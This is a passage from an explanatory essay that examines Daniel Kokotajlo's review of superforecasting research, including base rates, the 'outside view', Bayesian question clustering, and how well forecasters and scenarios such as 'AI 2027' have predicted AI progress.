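But forecasters chose when to use a comparison class and when to tick the box. Post-mortems had the worst score, which Chang and colleagues attributed to people usually conducting them after a bad forecast. Kokotajlo worried that a similar explanation might apply to comparison classes, since questions with a good comparison class may be easier, such as whether an event that happened in 19 of the last 20 years will happen again.

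Standardized scores would remove much of this problem by comparing people only on the same question. The paper describes the scores in this table as standardized, but they look like raw scores. Standardized scores should average around zero, and elsewhere in the paper the untrained forecasters of year 4 average −0.01. In this table the same group averages 0.49, and every other figure is also positive. If the scores are raw, Kokotajlo's worry applies in full.

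The significance test also overstates the evidence, because it treats every explanation as independent. The 6,714 explanations from trained forecasters came from far fewer people, many of whom must have written dozens. A few very good forecasters who liked using comparison classes could have produced much of the result.

Kokotajlo does not mention that "other perspectives" was significantly associated with worse scores. This result is in tension with the third step of his recipe, which is to seek out other people's views. Perhaps forecasters looked for other perspectives mainly when a question was difficult, in which case the advice could still be good. But by the same reasoning, comparison classes may have done well because forecasters used them mainly on easy questions.

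Even at face value, the data leave most of the advantage of training unexplained. Only 9% of trained forecasters' explanations had the comparison class tag. Their explanations averaged about 0.40 overall and would have averaged about 0.43 without the tagged ones, well below the untrained forecasters' 0.49. Tagged use of comparison classes therefore accounts for about a quarter of the gap. The true share could be larger if people used base rates without tagging them, or smaller if the tagged questions were easy. Chang and colleagues warn against concluding that the other principles played no role, because they designed all ten principles to work together.

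### Which base rate applied to Iraq?

Chang and colleagues illustrate the value of base rates with the US intelligence failure over Iraq. In 2002 the agencies stated with high confidence that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, and a commission later found that it had none. The paper points out that the agencies' assessments contained no discussion of how common such weapons were. It offers three possible figures:

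| Comparison class | Countries with weapons | Base rate |
|---|---|---|
| All countries, nuclear weapons only | 8 of 194 | 4% |
| All countries, nuclear, chemical or biological weapons | 26 of 194 | 13% |
| Middle Eastern countries, any of these weapons | 3 of 18 | 17% |

All three are far below the near certainty that policymakers took from the assessments. A base rate also shows how strong the other evidence would have to be. At 17%, the odds are 1 to 5 that a country has such weapons. To reach 95%, or odds of 19 to 1, an analyst would need evidence 95 times as likely to appear if the weapons existed as if they did not. From 13%, the analyst would need evidence about 120 times as likely. Analysts who had done this calculation might have asked whether their sources were that good.

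However, the base rate in this example depends heavily on the choice of class. The highest figure is four times the lowest, and none of the three classes accounts for Iraq's history. Iraq had used chemical weapons in the 1980s, and a class of countries that had once had such weapons and then obstructed inspectors might have given a much higher base rate. The paper says that analysts should have asked how often countries acquire these weapons in a given period, but its figures show how many countries have them. The authors also picked this case knowing that the agencies had been wrong. A low base rate does not rule an event out, as forecasters learned from the tournament's question about the South and East China Sea.

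### Why did Kokotajlo favour the outside view?

Kokotajlo's other main argument comes from *Expert Political Judgment*, Tetlock's earlier study of expert predictions. Tetlock scored forecasts on calibration and on "discrimination", meaning how well they separated what happened from what did not. By Kokotajlo's account, many experts did worse than chance. Formal statistical models and simple extrapolations of each case's past trend did much better than every group of experts. Kokotajlo called this strong evidence for the outside view.

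It is stronger evidence for simple rules than for reference classes. Someone who extends a country's past growth rate into the future is using that country's own history, not the record of similar countries. Kokotajlo also said he did not know much about the formal models, which may have relied on details of the case that a pure outside view would ignore. Such models are also often unavailable. *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting*, co-written by members of the GJP, notes that the team had no statistical models for most of the tournament's questions.

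In the older study, hedgehogs, who had one big idea, were confident in their predictions but less accurate than foxes, who doubted theirs. Tetlock still did not want to get rid of hedgehogs, because he thought they did the deep thinking needed to build detailed causal models and raise good questions, which foxes could then evaluate and combine.

He took a similar view of storytelling, meaning imagining a detailed scenario and judging its probability by how plausible it seems. People tend to assign too much probability to vivid stories. While answering a series of questions on the forecasting site Metaculus about the chances of human extinction from different causes, Kokotajlo realized partway through that his answers were going to add up to more than 100%. Tetlock's remedy was to counter stories with other stories, for example by imagining how past events could have turned out differently.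 The superforecaster Kokotajlo interviewed said that forum members now often appointed a "red team" to argue against the apparent consensus.

Kokotajlo also inferred that using the outside view at every opportunity would not have beaten the GJP's pooled forecasts, though it might have come close. Half the forecasters had learned to use reference classes, so presumably at least one of them used the method a great deal, yet the pooled forecasts did at least as well as nearly all the individuals. He noticed that superforecasters often averaged the results from several reference classes, which makes the choice of any one class less important.

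The experiment shows that the training worked as a package, but not that base rates were the main reason. The early accuracy of trained forecasters fits the idea that base rates gave them better starting points. In 2019, two years before he partly changed his mind, Kokotajlo advised forecasters to start with the outside view, adjust it cautiously, and rely on it "far more than we would naturally be inclined" to do. His summary page lists the outside view twelfth of fifteen practices, a cautious position that suits the evidence better than his post's enthusiasm.

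## Do the lessons carry over to forecasting AI?

AI Impacts wanted to forecast advanced AI, possibly decades ahead, but the tournament's questions were mainly about politics over the next year or so. Kokotajlo called this a major limitation. He quoted Tetlock's admission that there is no evidence anyone can forecast politics or economics ten years out "beyond the excruciatingly obvious". In Tetlock's older study, the experts' accuracy fell towards chance when they forecast five years ahead.

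Kokotajlo still expected the lessons to transfer, because the practices look like general skills for finding the truth rather than tricks that only work in geopolitics, and because people who were accurate on one type of question tended to be accurate on others. Mellers and colleagues had sorted the tournament's questions by answer format, by region and by how long they stayed open, and scored each person on each type. People's scores on the different types were positively correlated, and a single underlying factor accounted for much of the variation.

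That is good evidence of a general skill within the tournament, but it is little evidence of skill at forecasting AI. Forecasters who did well on the eurozone also did well on China, but a keen reader of the news can follow both. None of the three ways of sorting questions separated technology from politics. The comparison by duration is also limited, because "long" questions lasted about a year and no question in those two years stayed open for more than 418 days.

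The superforecaster Kokotajlo interviewed guessed that some technological trends are fairly easy to forecast, such as the falling price of computer hardware or solar panels, but that the appearance of new technologies is very hard to predict. AI forecasting involves both kinds of prediction. Kokotajlo added that the practices could be worth adopting even if they only help in the short run, since 300 days' warning of an important AI milestone is much better than 100.

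For distant, vague questions, Tetlock proposes "Bayesian question clustering", in which the forecaster looks for precise questions that will be answered soon and that bear on the larger one. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that AI will transform the economy by 2045, and picks the near-term question of whether AI will be able to do a certain job by next year. They think a yes is 60% likely if the transformation is coming and 30% likely if it isn't. A yes then doubles the odds from 1:4 to 1:2, which raises the probability to 33%. A no lowers it to about 12.5%. A second yes on an equally informative question would raise it to 50%, but only if the two questions don't measure the same thing.

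The hard part is choosing the 60% and the 30%. People who disagree about 2045 may also disagree about those numbers, and nobody can score them until 2045. When Kokotajlo wrote his review, Tetlock was still planning to test the idea.

### Which past cases resemble advanced AI?

Kokotajlo's footnotes include an objection from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for his warnings about advanced AI. When two sides disagree about which past cases are similar, each can insist on its own reference class, a stalemate Yudkowsky calls "reference class tennis". To break it, they have to discuss what causes what, which is the inside view. Yudkowsky accepts that base rates work well for ordinary matters such as planning Christmas shopping, but thinks that in many other contexts they can't compete with a good theory.

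Economic growth is a good example. In an interview with the editor Clara Collier, published as *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026), Kokotajlo criticized economists who rule out growth above 10% a year because it has never happened. He argued that growth rates have risen over the centuries, so the longer record suggests they could rise again. Collier pointed out that at almost any moment in history, a forecaster would have been right to predict that no Industrial Revolution was about to happen. These arguments all appeal to history but lead to different forecasts. Superforecasters often average such forecasts, but someone still has to decide which ones to include.

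However, people also call things unprecedented far too readily. In 2019, Kokotajlo gave the example of someone who insists that historical averages are useless for Syria because the world is changing so fast. He thought the GJP's evidence showed that base rates are more useful in geopolitics than people expect, but acknowledged that some questions about advanced AI might be real exceptions.

### Why did Kokotajlo turn against the term "outside view"?

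In June 2021 Kokotajlo argued in *Taboo "Outside View"* that people should stop using the term altogether. It had originally meant reference class forecasting, but from his memory of hundreds of conversations he listed many other things that people now called the outside view:

- extending a trend into the future
- averaging the results of several methods
- adjusting an estimate to correct for a suspected bias
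- deferring to experts, markets or conventional wisdom
- distrusting a claim because it sounds like science fiction
- starting from a "prior" that is really just an intuition

He guessed that only about 20% of uses still involved a reference class. Researcher Ajeya Cotra's well-known model of when transformative AI will arrive was on both this list and his list of things people called the inside view.

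His main complaint was that people treated the evidence for reference class forecasting as support for the other methods. Suppose someone thinks their friends are biased towards expecting AI soon, and so adds a few years to their own forecast. They have chosen the size of the adjustment by intuition and ignored any biases in the other direction. That may be reasonable, but the tournament provides no evidence for it. Kokotajlo also rejected the common practice of making one "outside" estimate and one "inside" estimate and averaging them with weights chosen by intuition. He wrote that this was neither Tetlock's advice nor a lesson of the tournaments, and admitted that he had sometimes done it himself.

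The same criticism applies to his 2019 review, which counted the success of trend extrapolation as evidence for the outside view, though he later defined the two as different tools. The difference matters for AI because there is plenty of data on trends, such as computing power and test scores, but it's unclear whether any past event is similar enough to serve as a reference class. A forecaster can therefore doubt that AI has a useful base rate and still have good reason to extend the trends.

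Two reviewers on LessWrong, the forum where the essay appeared, thought he had gone too far. One said that people also misuse words like "truth" and "entropy", which is no reason to give them up, and that tabooing a word was meant only as a temporary exercise to clarify one's thinking. This reviewer would have just asked people to consider being more specific. The other still found the broad distinction useful, saying that the methods on the outside list involve looking for patterns, while those on the inside list involve looking at mechanisms and causes.

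Kokotajlo called the more moderate version "very sensible" but stood by his own. He accepted that the items on each list might have something in common, but saw no good evidence that this made the methods on one list more reliable. The reviewers are probably right that the broad distinction helps people describe an argument. But Kokotajlo is right about the evidence, because the GJP never tested such a broad category.

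In a comment on the review on 13 December 2021, Kokotajlo wrote that he still endorsed it, and he quoted his essay against the term to show what he now disagreed with.

### How well have good forecasters predicted AI?

The best direct test comes from the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), a group that Tetlock helped to found. As it explains in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, FRI brought together 169 superforecasters and subject experts between June and October 2022 to forecast threats to humanity, including AI. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. FRI's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what actually happened in AI:

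| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| AI's score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| AI's score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated progress, the superforecasters by more. If the four results were independent, we could multiply their probabilities, and this set of outcomes would be about 65 times as likely on the experts' forecasts as on the superforecasters'. But the same advances in language models lie behind all four results, so they are closer to one big surprise than to four separate ones.

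The superforecasters did better on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed only 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. In both fields the superforecasters expected less change than the experts did, which made their forecasts more accurate when a technology stalled but less accurate when one advanced quickly.

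Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both were much more accurate than a sample of the educated public. Yet individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. This was partly because many questions were about unlikely events or slow-moving quantities. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but even the median didn't clearly beat the trend rule. These results support two lessons from the review, pooling forecasts and taking trends seriously.

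FRI also checked whether the more accurate forecasters held different views about the risk of human extinction and other long-run dangers. The correlations were all close to zero, so nobody can yet use the forecasters' short-run scores to settle their disagreement about the long run. This doesn't directly test question clusters, which depend on what each answer implies rather than on who got it right.

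Since 2025, FRI has also run a regular survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the public. In its first report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI solution to the one on the Navier–Stokes equations. An early solution doesn't by itself make the 60% forecast wrong, but few people expected one so soon. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, admits that he had given a solution by the end of 2027 a 7% chance.

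Todd, a member of the panel, concluded in October 2026 that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI progress the most, and that experts had been somewhat closer. For example, he forecast that the best score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, would be 32% by the end of 2026, and most of the panel forecast less. The best score was already 40% at the end of 2025 and reached 94% by September 2026. But most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment.

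The superforecasters have since changed their minds more than the experts. FRI's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the two groups' answers from summer 2025 and from April and May 2026 on how important AI will be by 2040. On a ten-point scale, the superforecasters' average rose by 0.39 and the experts' by 0.20, although the experts' average remained slightly higher. On some questions, superforecasters now expect faster progress than the experts do. Their median forecast for when AI will reliably complete software tasks that take a human expert eight hours is 2028, compared with 2030 for the experts.

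Even the new forecasts soon looked cautious. Both groups expected that by the end of 2026, AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a person about three and a half hours. By 8 May, before the survey closed, a new model had reached three hours and six minutes.

This pattern fits the GJP's finding that frequent updaters got their advantage from later news. A superforecaster who revises quickly may forecast AI well over the next few months, but that did not help someone who had to plan in 2022 using the forecasts available then.

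People who follow AI closely have done better over short periods. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* (2026) covers forecasts for the end of 2025 by 421 people, mostly junior AI professionals. Their median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. They were almost exactly right on a test of machine learning research. However, they overestimated progress on one programming test and underestimated it by 20 percentage points on a cybersecurity test. They expected three leading AI companies to have combined annualized revenue of $16 billion, about half the actual $30.4 billion.

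Comparing these people's accuracy directly with that of FRI's 2022 forecasters would be unfair, because the FRI forecasters had to look up to three years ahead. The FrontierMath forecasts are easier to compare. FRI's panel answered later than the survey's respondents, but most of the panel expected a lower score by the end of 2026 than the respondents expected by the end of 2025. But half of the respondents thought AI would surpass humans at every task by 2030, so a group like this might have done badly in a year of slow progress. Respondents with shorter timelines were about as accurate as those with longer ones.

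Kokotajlo ranks past performance first, but only past performance "in the same broad domain". In the results on AI, a good record of forecasting geopolitics identified people who were much better than the public, but not the best forecasters. Someone choosing AI forecasters should therefore give more weight to their record on AI questions than to their record on other questions.

### Can stories be good forecasts?

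Kokotajlo's best-known forecasts are detailed stories, though his 2019 review called this method "unpromising" by itself. For the first of them, *What 2026 looks like* (Kokotajlo, 2021), he wrote a history of 2022, assumed it had happened, wrote a history of 2023 on that basis, and continued year by year.

Kokotajlo thought this could avoid some of the usual problems. He pointed out that most authors begin with an ending and arrange the plot to reach it, whereas real events run forwards. Writing out the steps can also show that an outcome is more or less plausible than it seemed. He told Collier that scenarios complement ordinary forecasting rather than replace it, and that a full story is certain to get many things wrong. If a story has ten steps, each 80% likely given the ones before it, the chance that all of them happen is about 11%.

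In April 2025, Kokotajlo and several colleagues published *AI 2027*, a longer scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superhuman during 2027. A summary reposted by Manuel, a forum user, lists trend extrapolations, wargames and expert feedback among the scenario's sources.

The table gives some of the predictions from both scenarios that later assessments have checked.

| Scenario | Prediction | What happened |
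|---|---|---|
| 2021 | By 2025, developers care less about making models bigger than about letting them work longer and in organized groups | Broadly right |
| 2021 | The US restricts chip exports to China in 2024 | It did so in late 2022 |
| 2021 | The chip shortage eases in 2024 | It got worse |
| 2021 | AI propaganda helps to split the internet into separate political camps by 2026 | It did not |
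| 2025 | AI scores 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| 2025 | The leading US company is three to nine months ahead of its rivals in late 2025 | Zero to two months |
| 2025 | China brings its AI projects together by mid-2026 | No sign of it |
| 2025 | The largest AI company has annualized revenue of $38 billion in September 2026 | About $65 billion |

The 2021 scenario has a strong reputation. In April 2025 Scott Alexander wrote in *Introducing AI 2027*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, that Kokotajlo "got it all right", before listing exceptions that included the dates of the chip controls and of AI's success at the board game Diplomacy. Alexander had helped to write *AI 2027*, so this was hardly an independent assessment. But Collier, who describes herself as an instinctive moderate, also found the 2021 scenario "frighteningly accurate".

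Kokotajlo was more modest, telling Collier that he had been somewhat lucky with the exact years and had "basically missed" on propaganda, though he was unsure how large its real effect had been. He had also expected developers to create AI agents by training language models to play games, but they used mathematics, programming and web research.

None of this produces anything like a Brier score. The 2021 essay put no probabilities on most of its claims, so a reader has to decide which claims to score and how close each must be to be counted as correct. There is also a selection effect, because Kokotajlo wrote the essay for a workshop on such scenarios, and people are more likely to revisit a scenario years later if it came true.

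*AI 2027* is easier to grade because it contains more numbers. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that AI was progressing at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They used this figure to adjust the later dates. The scenario's takeoff begins in early 2027, 21 months after publication. At 65% of the pace, those 21 months become 32, which moves the start to late 2027. After also allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, they moved it to mid-2028.

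The 65% depends on debatable choices. Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged within categories first, because seven of their fifteen measures concerned computing power. A plain average of all the measures gives 75%, and the median is 84%. One graph published with the scenario also contained an error. AI's progress on longer programming tasks was 66% of the pace in that graph, but 104% of the pace in a corrected version.

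Kokotajlo and his colleagues later raised the overall estimate to between 70% and 90% in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The increase doesn't necessarily mean that progress had sped up, because they had also dropped some older predictions that were too optimistic, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores. They called their prediction about public concern over AI their biggest error, since the survey they were using showed no increase. Todd still ranks *AI 2027* among the most accurate forecasts of the period.

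In the same update, Kokotajlo compared the scenario's pace with three other ways of estimating when AI will be able to replace a company's programmers, which extended trends in the length of tasks AI can complete, in how much it speeds up programmers, and in company revenue. All of them gave similar dates, which made him more confident. Using several models follows the last step of the recipe in his 2019 review, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because Kokotajlo chose the inputs to all three himself. He and his colleagues also acknowledged that they might have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views.
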